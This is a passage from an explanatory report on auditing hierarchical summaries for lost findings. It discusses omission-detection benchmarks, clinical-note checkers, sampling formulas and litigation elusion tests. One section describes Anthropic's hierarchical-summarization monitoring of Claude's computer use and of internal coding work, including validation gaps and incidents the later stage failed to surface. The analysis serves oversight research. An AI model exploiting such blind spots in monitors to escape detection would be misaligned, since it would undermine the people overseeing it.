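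Adding the sentence to the final report protects the hospital network but leaves the summaries below it wrong for anyone who reads or reuses them. The auditor therefore has the summarizer rewrite the step-2 summary to include the number and the temperature, and then rewrite the two summaries above it. The auditor then checks all three again, because if the length limit hasn't changed, the restored finding may have pushed out another one.

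The auditor next checks the sibling leaves, in this case the other 19 reports under the same step-2 summary. The auditor should also search the other branches, because a summarizer that drops the conditions of one test may do so everywhere. Suppose a search for low temperatures across all 10,000 leaves finds two more sites with failed starts in the cold, each in a different branch and each summarized only as "one site reported failures." The first failure now looks like part of a pattern, which none of the three step-2 summarizers could have detected because each had only one of the three reports.

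These two reports should not go into the survival rate. The auditor found them by looking where problems were likely, so including them would make the hierarchy look worse than it is. Report 6,214 still counts as a loss after the repair because the sample measures the frozen hierarchy, not the corrected one.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor should write a rule for when to enlarge it. For instance, any omission that changes the conclusion might trigger a second random sample of the same size. Without such a rule, the people who commissioned the summary can dismiss an embarrassing result as a one-off.

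### Anthropic's two-layer monitoring

In October 2024, Anthropic launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Some misuse of the feature is visible only when many requests are viewed together. A request to click a button, for example, might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Anthropic's *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the two layers of summaries the company built to tell such cases apart, and of how its staff checked them.

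The lower layer condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. The upper layer combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a usage summary that breaks down what the user was doing, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm category, which staff use to decide what to review. It is instructed to flag clearly harmful use even when the written guidance doesn't cover it, which let the system catch unanticipated attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

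For the lower layer, staff compared summaries with the original interactions, which came from both real use and internal attempts to provoke misuse. They rated each summary on a four-point scale ("Yes," "Mostly," "Partially," "No") for accuracy and for completeness, which checks whether the summary left out evidence from the original. They judged 96% of the summaries sufficiently accurate and 98% sufficiently complete, counting "Yes" or "Mostly" as sufficient.

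However, the 98% is a share of summaries, not the share of evidence that the summaries kept. If one interaction in 100 contained evidence of misuse and the summarizer dropped it every time, 99% of the summaries could still be complete. The deliberate misuse in the sample makes total failure unlikely, but Sumers and colleagues report neither the sample's size nor a separate figure for harmful interactions. They describe the sample as "diversified." Such a sample is sensible for finding different kinds of error, but it makes the percentage hard to generalize to ordinary traffic.

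The check on the upper layer had a more serious gap. A reviewer first read the usage summary. If they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, they then read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts, which can show that the cited prompts were unrepresentative. But if the summary looked harmless, the reviewer did not go on to read the raw prompts, so the check could not reveal evidence that the summary had left out.

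Sumers and colleagues then measured precision (the share of flagged cases that were real violations) and recall (the share of violations the system flagged) against the same human judgments. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users break the rules and the usage summaries omit the evidence against five of them. If the system flags the other 15 and reviewers confirm them all, measured recall is 15 out of 15, or 100%, while true recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

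Reading the raw prompts of a few randomly chosen users, regardless of their summaries, would close the gap. Sumers and colleagues note that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at scale. A small sample would avoid most of the scale problem, and privacy concerns cannot have ruled out human review in every case, since staff had already read some real interactions to validate the lower layer.

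Anthropic kept using the method and reported in March 2025 that it had helped in investigations of misuse (Anthropic, 2025). By August, *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) listed it as a tool for monitoring computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. The company later applied a similar approach to its own employees' use of Claude. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes a model that flags roughly 10,000 cases a week in internal coding work. A second model removes common false alarms, and a recursive summarization tool condenses the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Those transcripts could serve as a small leaf audit of the summarization tool if the researcher chose them at random, without regard to the summaries, but the report does not explain how the researcher chooses them.

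By April 2026, the number of transcripts read by hand had risen to about 50 a week. In a risk update that month, Anthropic disclosed that the first stage of the monitoring had flagged two incidents, but the later stage, which filters and summarizes the flags, never brought them to a researcher's attention. The company thought this was probably because the later stage prioritized more serious risks. Because it had records from both stages, it could tell that the first had worked and that the incidents were lost in the later one.

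## How well people and models notice what is missing

A leaf audit depends on its checker, the person or model that judges whether a leaf's decisive content is present in a summary. A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of real omissions it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete summaries it wrongly flags. When a checker overlooks an omission, the auditor records a lost finding as a surviving one, so the audit overstates how well the hierarchy preserves findings.

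### Spotting deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on an unusually easy version of the task. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The input averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program that compares files line by line could solve every case.

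The researchers scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the deleted lines and few others. Of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2% when it could reason at length before answering. It reached 95.4% on the numbers and 87.3% on the poems but only 30.9% on the code, where no model scored above 40%.

The researchers also tested three of the models on the opposite task, spotting lines from Harry Potter that had been inserted into the poems and the code. The models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. Part of that gap may be because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a code change more than an ordinary line of code would.

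Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the others. Attention can pick out an inserted line but has no text to pick out where a line was deleted. To test this, they put the words "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker at every gap would help a person too. An auditor also couldn't use such markers, because placing them requires already knowing where something is missing.

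All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores may be out of date even for this simple task. More recent evidence comes from a harder task.

### A test with clinical notes

Comparing lines doesn't help when a summary rewords its source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also ran the census of AI scribes, studied this case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They tested whether an LLM judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems, can find what the note leaves out.

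For that, the team needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. It could not treat clinicians' own notes as the correct answer, because all 98 that it examined differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered, and on average in 7 to 11 ways. It therefore worked from the transcripts:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three model critics check the list.
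2. The team uses the list to repair the clinician's note, which becomes the clean version.
3. The team removes one fact from a copy of the clean note, or adds or alters one instead.
4. For removals, a panel of models from different families confirms that the fact is gone and that the note still reads naturally.

This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a missing fact and 202 with an added or altered one. The team also tried the first step on consultations it had written itself, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. Removing a fact was harder than listing it. The panel rejected 55 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, mostly because it was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appear in more than one place, so the benchmark also includes pairs in which part of the fact remains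 or the note restates all of it elsewhere.

Fox and colleagues also had models grade how much each fact mattered, a judgment that every leaf audit requires. Without written guidance, two leading models barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662. The improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the second comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of facts. But the rubric also worked for a clinician from outside the study, who used it to grade 12 findings from the scribe census. Nine grades matched the existing ones exactly, and the other three were one grade away. An auditor who wants two checkers to agree on which facts are decisive should probably write down the criteria first.

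### Why asking "is anything missing?" fails

The main test compared eight judges that differed in three ways: whether they checked accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, whether they gave a yes/no verdict or a score, and whether they were asked once or eight times. For each judge, the researchers measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would get 0.50. The judges got between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

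In practice there is no clean version to compare with, so a judge has to assess each note on its own. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be noise. The judges that gave a yes/no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

The usual remedies mostly changed how often a judge flagged notes overall, without making it much better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. Asking about completeness, asking for a score and asking eight times each raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average. The team also tested a judge from its own production system, whose prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection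 from 13.1% to 25.6%. This caused no extra false alarms, though the judge was already flagging 12.1% of clean notes.

Fox and colleagues then let an optimizer rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored better. The best rewrite of one prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on new notes.

A large reasoning budget raised a plain judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out part of the data. The judge also got better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap between those and omissions remained.

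The imbalance also appeared when the team repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model. These designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. However, one of them flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean notes. So a general judge's performance on single notes depends on the model, and a newer model might do better than the ones in this study.

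### Listing the facts first

The remedy that worked was replacing the open question with many specific ones. The checker first lists the facts in the source, then looks for each one in the note, much as a leaf auditor does.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts from the transcript alone, another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, and later calls check whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The second is a single prompt from one of the optimizer's earlier runs, which tells the model to list and check the facts within one answer. This prompt had performed poorly under a tight limit on reasoning but worked once the model had room to follow the instruction. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

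| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best general judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best general judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both versions still miss most omissions. They do better on omissions graded critical, of which the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note and identifies the missing fact. The single prompt costs about $0.05 per note but returns only a score, so a person has to compare the note with its transcript to find what is wrong.

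A list of facts alone helps a judge only a little in detecting omissions. When a general judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate present-or-absent verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79.

How a checker combines those verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. If the pipeline averages them into a coverage score, one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. On the held-out notes, a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the same verdicts and false-alarm rate, flagging any note with a missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

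This kind of forward check also doesn't replace a backward check. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.66 on added or altered facts, well below the general judges, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still include invented ones.

### Is the test circular?

The team built its benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline works by listing facts from transcripts, partly with the same models. It might therefore do well only because it resembles the test. Fox and colleagues give several replies:

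- A deliberately simple recipe that also lists facts, but with its own prompts and a different model to extract them, did about as well as the pipeline on the same pairs.
- The method for listing facts had recovered nearly all the facts that people had listed independently.
- A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best general judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time.

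These replies address the shared prompts and models better than the more basic problem. If the test defines an omission as an item missing from a list, it will favor any checker that works from a list. The physician also co-wrote the paper, and in six of the ten cases the pipeline had identified the same fact that the team had deleted. No outside clinician has labeled the benchmark's omissions.

In a more independent test, the researchers ran both checkers on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The census had verified an omission in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the census had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the 87 notes, with a false-alarm rate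 of 5.2%.

The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission. In 34 of them, it identified the same missing fact as the census, judging by a rough comparison of the wording. So the approach finds real omissions, but an auditor can't reuse a threshold from one kind of document on another. Someone has to set it again for each kind, using summaries that people have already checked.

Neither checker reliably detects that a fact is missing from one part of a note when the note restates it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, a rate no better than its false-alarm rate. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination but still mentioned in the assessment. A leaf auditor would often count that finding as preserved,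 because someone who reads the whole summary can still find it. The omission matters if a hurried reader looks only under the heading where the finding belongs, or if the next summarizer draws mainly on that section.

### Three other detectors

Any such checker has to decide which facts matter and whether the summary covers them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, deal only with coverage, which they test by altering the source. Suppose a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method changes "three quarters" to "two thirds" and measures how likely a language model finds the existing summary under each version of the transcript. If the summary mentions the three quarters, it should become less likely after the change. If it leaves out the figure, the change should make little difference. In symbols, the method calculates

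Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests that the fact is missing.

The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with a chosen fact included in one summary of each pair and missing from the other. They report AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen incomplete summary as more suspicious than a randomly chosen complete one, which would be 0.5 for a coin flip. Averaged over up to three alterations per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.640. When the researchers shuffled the alterations so that they no longer matched the fact in question, the score dropped almost to chance, so the signal does depend on the right fact.

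Replacing a word in the source with a synonym also changes the summary's likelihood. When the researchers subtracted that effect, AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. The comparable uncorrected scores, from a single alteration per fact, were 0.713 to 0.779. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries. This is a serious weakness for audits of hierarchies, because every layer rewords the one below.

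*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) focuses on identifying which facts matter, based on what clinicians included in past summaries. The dataset pairs the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions (2.9 million sentences) with the summary a clinician wrote for each admission. GPT-5-mini labeled whether each sentence's content appeared in the clinician's summary, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. To check a new AI-written summary, the system ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by predicted importance and asks an LLM which of the top 100 the summary does not cover.

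Two clinicians reviewed the system's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, mixed with candidates from a second system in which an LLM judged importance. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each candidate.

| How the system judges importance | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from clinicians' past summaries | 56.4% | 28.4% |
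| Judged by an LLM | 33.2% | 6.8% |

A check with the learned model cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. The review measured only how many flags were right, and nobody read the full records to look for omissions the system had missed. The reviewers also saw no control items, such as unimportant sentences, to test how readily they confirmed candidates. The top 100 sentences contained, on average, only about half of those labeled important, which limits what the system can find.

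A leaf auditor has another reason for caution, because a model that learns from what clinicians usually mention may give a low rank to kinds of findings they have rarely seen, and these are sometimes decisive. The method also needs many human-written summaries, which an organization may not have for its current question.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. An LLM scores every source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, and the system shows a reviewer the sentences that pass a threshold on both scores. The researchers set the two thresholds together on a calibration set of documents in which a stronger model has labeled the true omissions.

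With the paper's main settings, they can be 95% confident that the expected share of a document's omissions that the system fails to show is at most 15%. This holds under certain conditions:

- The calibration documents and the new documents are independent draws from the same population. If the documents change, someone has to calibrate the system again.
- The labels define what counts as an omission. On one set of short consultations, the system missed 3.3% of the omissions according to the model's labels but 21.0% according to one clinician's.
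- The 15% is an average over documents. It does not apply to any particular document or type of document.

The guarantee can require a lot of reading. On the three datasets with the longest sources, the system showed reviewers 62% to 72% of all source sentences. It caught about 90% of omissions across the five datasets, but still missed at least one in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

For a leaf audit, the average causes a more basic problem, because a document without omissions counts as a 0% miss rate. In the running example, only about 5 of the 10,000 leaves have an omission. A system that never flagged anything would miss 100% of the omissions in those five leaves but score 0% on the other 9,995, so its average would be about 0.05%, far below the 15% limit. To get a useful guarantee, the auditor would have to calibrate only on leaves with known omissions. The method needs at least 19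 of these at these settings, and the hierarchy has only about five.

### How well people do

People also miss many omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and, unlike the models, roughly the same share of the factual errors. However, their task was different, and they had no source document to check against.

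Having the source probably helps people notice omissions. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians compared summaries with the original records and highlighted important content that was missing. Without assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions. When they also had the system's flags, the flags and their own highlights together covered 79.0%, and a review still took about 11 minutes. A model had decided what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have considered some of the "missed" items unimportant. Other published detection rates for people go as high as 92%, but on easier tasks.

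Tests like these contain far more omissions than a typical leaf audit. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Reading documents is a different task, but an auditor who has opened several hundred leaves without finding anything may well become less attentive too. Detection rates from tests full of planted errors are probably too high for an audit in which only one leaf in 500 is decisive.

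### What false alarms do to a full check

An organization might prefer to run an automatic checker on all 10,000 leaves instead of sampling. The pipeline's rates from the clinical notes can illustrate the result, though nobody has measured them on a hierarchy like the running example.

| Leaves | Number | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an omission | 5 | 24.6% | About 1 |
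| Without an omission | 9,995 | 2.7% | About 270 |

Only about one in 220 of the pipeline's flags would be correct. The single prompt would find about 2 of the 5 omissions and raise about 620 false alarms. For half of the pipeline's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 8,000. The estimate of 270 false alarms for the pipeline is uncertain because the 2.7% rate behind it comes from only three false alarms among 112 clean notes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, or about 90 to 760 false alarms.

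The checker could still be worth running. A person could read the 271 flagged leaves in about 45 hours, compared with about 1,670 for the whole archive, and a flagged leaf would be about nine times as likely as a random one to contain an omission. But the checker would miss about four of the five omissions on average, and if it misses them independently, it would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the five. Finding nothing in all 271 leaves would therefore be only weak evidence that the report was complete.

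The raw number of flags would also greatly overstate how much the hierarchy loses, implying that 2.7% of leaves contain an omission when the true figure is 0.05%. An auditor who draws 300 leaves at random can expect about eight false alarms, few enough to resolve by hand in an afternoon. Low sensitivity is harder to fix by rereading flagged leaves, because the missed omissions are in unflagged leaves. The auditor needs a larger sample to make up for them.

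## How many leaves must be sampled

If an audit turns up no omissions, the report may be complete, or the auditor may have read too few leaves. How seriously to take the second possibility depends on the number of leaves in the collection (N), the number drawn at random (n), and the number whose decisive evidence is missing from the final report (D). The simplest calculation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

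### The chance of drawing a lost finding

Each draw has a D/N chance of picking one of the D leaves. If that chance stayed the same throughout, all n draws would miss with probability (1 − D/N)ⁿ, so the sample would contain at least one omission with probability

P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ.

The running example has N = 10,000 leaves and D = 5 lost findings. A sample of 300 leaves would take one person about 50 hours to read and has a 13.9% chance (1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰) of containing at least one of the lost findings.

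This binomial formula is slightly off, because an auditor doesn't put a leaf back after reading it. The first draw misses with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying all n fractions gives the exact result for a finite collection, known as the hypergeometric formula:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 300 leaves the answer is 14.1%. A quick way to check it is to start from the lost findings. Each has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, and the chance that all five stay out is about 0.97⁵, or 85.9%.

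Solving for n gives the number of leaves an auditor must read for a 95% chance of drawing at least one omission from 10,000 leaves:

| Lost decisive leaves (D) | Binomial formula | Exact formula | Reading time for the exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 50 | 598 | 581 | 97 hours |
| 5 | 5,990 | 4,507 | 751 hours |
| 1 | 29,956 | 9,500 | 1,583 hours |

The binomial formula works well while the sample is a small part of the collection. At D = 5 it overstates the required sample size by a third, and at D = 1 it gives a sample size three times that of the collection. The exact requirement at D = 1 is 95% of the leaves, because the chance of including a particular leaf equals the fraction of leaves sampled.

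D counts only the decisive leaves that the hierarchy lost. An auditor could easily set D to 20 by mistake, counting all the decisive leaves, and so draw 1,390 leaves. That sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, but only a 53% chance of including at least one of the five that were lost.

This also makes a better summarizer harder to audit. If the hierarchy lost one finding instead of five, the required sample would grow from 4,507 leaves to 9,500.

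### What a clean sample rules out

If n randomly drawn leaves contain no omission, the 95% upper limit on the share of all leaves with an omission is about 3/n. This is known as the *rule of three*. If the true share is p, a sample of n leaves contains no omission with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

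For 300 leaves the limit is 1%, or about 100 leaves out of 10,000. If the true share were any higher, there would be a less than 5% chance that a sample of this size would contain no affected leaves. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true share is below 1%.

A limit of 100 provides little reassurance in the running example, which has only 20 decisive leaves. Even if the hierarchy had lost all 20, a sample of 300 leaves would contain none of them 54% of the time.

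### When the checker misses omissions

Veterinarians face a similar problem when they have to show that a herd or region is free of a disease. Absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test (*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*), so they test a sample and state how uncertain the result is. According to Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their formula makes neither assumption. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade"* gives the full formula, which starts from the hypergeometric probability of each possible number of infected animals in the sample, then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and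 false positives that could produce a given test result.

The formula becomes much simpler if someone rereads every flagged leaf and removes the false alarms. A leaf with an omission then counts as a find only if the auditor draws it and the checker notices the problem. With checker sensitivity s, the chance per draw falls from p to s × p, and AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* accordingly gives the chance of at least one find as 1 − (1 − s × p)ⁿ. For a finite collection, a close approximation is

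P ≈ 1 − (1 − s × n/N)ᴰ.

The single-prompt checker flagged 36.9% of the clinical notes that had an omission. At that sensitivity (s = 0.369), an auditor needs to sample about 160 leaves for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 500 omissions, compared with 59 if the checker missed nothing. For at least one of 50 omissions, the auditor needs about 1,575 leaves instead of 581. With five omissions, no sample is large enough, because checking all 10,000 leaves finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.631⁵, or 90%. With only one omission, the chance is 37%. To reach 95% with five omissions, a checker that reads every leaf would need a sensitivity of at least 45%.

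The upper limit after a clean sample changes in the same way, from 3/n to about 3/(s × n). For a sample of 300 leaves, the limit rises from 1% to 2.7%, or about 270 leaves.

The 90% figure depends on the checker's errors being independent. If it misses one of the five omissions because it misclassifies a certain kind of finding as unimportant, it will probably miss others of that kind. In the extreme case it detects either all five or none, and the chance of finding any by reading the whole collection is 37%, the same as if there were only one omission.

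Uncertainty about the checker's sensitivity, s, also lowers the chance of finding an omission. In *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, Green (2025) replaces the fixed sensitivity with a range of plausible values and warns that calculations with a fixed value may give samples that are too small. Suppose the checker's sensitivity is equally likely to be 20% or about 54%, which averages to 36.9%. The chance of finding at least one of five omissions in a full reading is then 83%, compared with 90% for a fixed sensitivity of 36.9%, because the lower sensitivity reduces the chance by more than the higher one increases it.

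False alarms need separate treatment, and veterinary surveys usually handle them with a cutpoint, the number of positive tests the surveyor will tolerate before concluding that the disease is present. Green's program searches for the smallest sample and cutpoint that meet both error limits, and stops with an error message if even testing the whole population would not meet them. A cutpoint helps little when omissions are as rare as in the running example, because false alarms far outnumber them.

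So a person has to reread the flagged leaves, and they can make mistakes too. APHIS, the animal health service of the US Department of Agriculture, warns that a protocol designed to eliminate false positives will have lower sensitivity, and that the sample size has to allow for this. If the rereader wrongly dismisses one real omission in ten, overall sensitivity drops from 36.9% to 33.2%, and the chance that a full reading finds at least one of the five omissions drops from 90% to 87%.

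Leaf auditors can borrow these formulas but probably not the sample sizes. In *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology*, a study of African swine fever in Timor-Leste, the survey plan for Atauro Island required only 29 random samples from a population of 5,000, because it was designed to detect the disease only if at least 10% of the population had it. A high threshold makes sense for a contagious disease, because an established infection will usually have spread. A finding that a summarizer drops from one branch doesn't spread to the others, so the auditor has no similar reason to expect many more omissions.

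### Finding, bounding and estimating

The number of leaves to sample also depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who only wants to show that a report is incomplete can stop after finding one decisive omission. With five omissions and a perfect checker, an auditor who reads the leaves in random order will find the first omission after about 1,670 leaves on average. The table's figure of 4,507 is higher because it allows for cases where the first omission turns up later than average.

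When the task is instead to put an upper limit on the number of omissions, finding one raises that limit but leaves the total uncertain. If a sample of 300 contains one omission, the 95% upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 160 leaves, but the true number could still be one. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* gives the same warning about disease surveys designed around a threshold. If all the tests are negative, the surveyor can conclude with a stated level of confidence that prevalence is below the threshold, but one positive test does not establish that it is above.

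Estimating a rate usually takes far more data than detecting a problem. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calculates that estimating the prevalence of brucellosis to within 3 percentage points takes a sample of 545 cattle if the true prevalence is about 15%. At that prevalence, by the binomial formula, 19 cattle are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one infected animal.

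The survival rate is even harder to estimate, because only decisive leaves provide information about it. To estimate a rate of about 75% to within 10 percentage points, the auditor needs about 72 decisive leaves. If one leaf in 500 is decisive, the auditor would have to draw about 36,000 leaves, more than three times as many as the collection holds. A sample of 300 contains 0.6 decisive leaves on average.

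An auditor who read the whole collection would know how many of these 20 findings survived, but would still know little about how the same summarizer will do on the next collection. If 15 of the 20 survive, the 95% interval for the underlying survival rate runs from about 53% to 89%. A better estimate requires a larger number of decisive items, which the auditor can get either by sampling risky sources at a higher rate or by planting known findings.

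### Sampling whole branches

Auditors may want to pick a few branches and read every leaf beneath them, because they would then have fewer summaries to check. In the running example, sampling 300 leaves individually would involve about 230 different step-2 summaries, while reading 15 complete branches of 20 leaves would involve only 15. Auditors would also see each summary next to everything that went into it, which makes it easier to recognize a pattern that isn't visible in any single leaf.

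Sampling whole branches works less well when losses cluster. Suppose one bad merge removed all five lost findings, so all five leaves are under the same step-2 summary. A sample of 15 out of 500 branches has a 3% chance of including that branch. A sample of 300 individual leaves has a 14% chance of including at least one of the five, regardless of where they are. Both samples contain 0.15 omissions on average, but the branch sample usually contains none and occasionally contains all five. If the five omissions were in different branches, the two methods would do equally well.

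Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which a sample of groups must grow to match a sample of individuals. For groups of equal size, Stevenson gives it as

1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of items sampled per group and ρ is the intracluster correlation. A ρ of 0 means that items in a group are no more alike than items in general, and a ρ of 1 means that they are all the same. With 20 leaves per branch and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 300 leaves provide about as much information as 103 drawn individually. With a ρ of 1 they are worth only 15. The design effect applies to estimating a rate, so for rare omissions it is safer to calculate the chance of a hit directly, as above.

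A leaf audit avoids most of this problem, because the auditor draws leaves individually and reads their siblings only after finding an omission.

### Elusion tests in litigation

Lawyers have years of experience with a test much like the leaf audit. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. When there are hundreds of thousands of documents, the lawyers use search terms, or software that learns from their decisions, to set most of them aside unread. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. The other side, however, wants to know the recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, which corresponds to a hierarchy's survival rate.

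Lilith Bat-Leah's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows that the same elusion rate can occur with very different recall. In her example, the software discards 100,000 documents, and lawyers find 5 relevant ones in a sample of 383. She puts the 95% interval at 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents. Recall would be between 91% and 99% if the search had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it had found only 4,000.

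Bat-Leah therefore starts from the recall that the parties need and works backward to the sample:

1. The search found 4,000 relevant documents, and the target is a recall of at least 75%. The search can then have missed at most 1,333.
2. Out of 100,000 discarded documents, that is an elusion rate of 1.33%.
3. The lawyers expect a true rate of about 0.65%. They look for the smallest sample in which a result of 0.65% would put the upper end of the 95% interval at 1.33%.

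The lawyers must sample 1,078 documents and find no more than 7 relevant ones. In the example they find 3, which puts the number of relevant documents missed between 60 and 810 and recall between 83% and 99%.

This works because relevant documents are fairly common even among the discards, but in the running example only 0.05% of leaves have an omission. The elusion rate itself could also badly mislead an auditor. If the hierarchy lost all 20 decisive findings, only 0.2% of leaves would have an omission, which would look excellent even though none of the findings survived.

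In 2023, Favro, the court-appointed special master in the Illinois federal patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, had to decide whether Deal Genius should search further for missing emails despite a very low elusion rate. The companies had fought over the emails for months. Deal Genius had set aside 590,706 documents, read a random sample of 2,397 and found 2 that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. It then agreed to run one more search, which combined words for the product with two people's names. That search returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. O2COOL asked for a broader version, which returned 50 documents, and Deal Genius refused to review them.

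Favro ordered the review. He noted that 50 documents were hardly a burden, and that the company's earlier searches had been incomplete. He also argued that the elusion test was in doubt because its sample had contained none of the 28 new documents.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Each discarded document had about a 0.4% chance of being sampled, so a sound random sample would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Finding two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 is consistent with a total of about 60 to 1,780 among all the discarded documents, and another 28 fit easily within that range. The test estimated the rate accurately but was unlikely to find a small group of related documents, which a search for two names found immediately.

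The order also cites a glossary by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack for the more general objection that a low elusion rate measures only what a search missed, without any regard to how much it found. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest adds that recall calculated from an elusion test assumes the lawyers made no mistakes on the documents they did read. He gives a hypothetical collection of five million documents:

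| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
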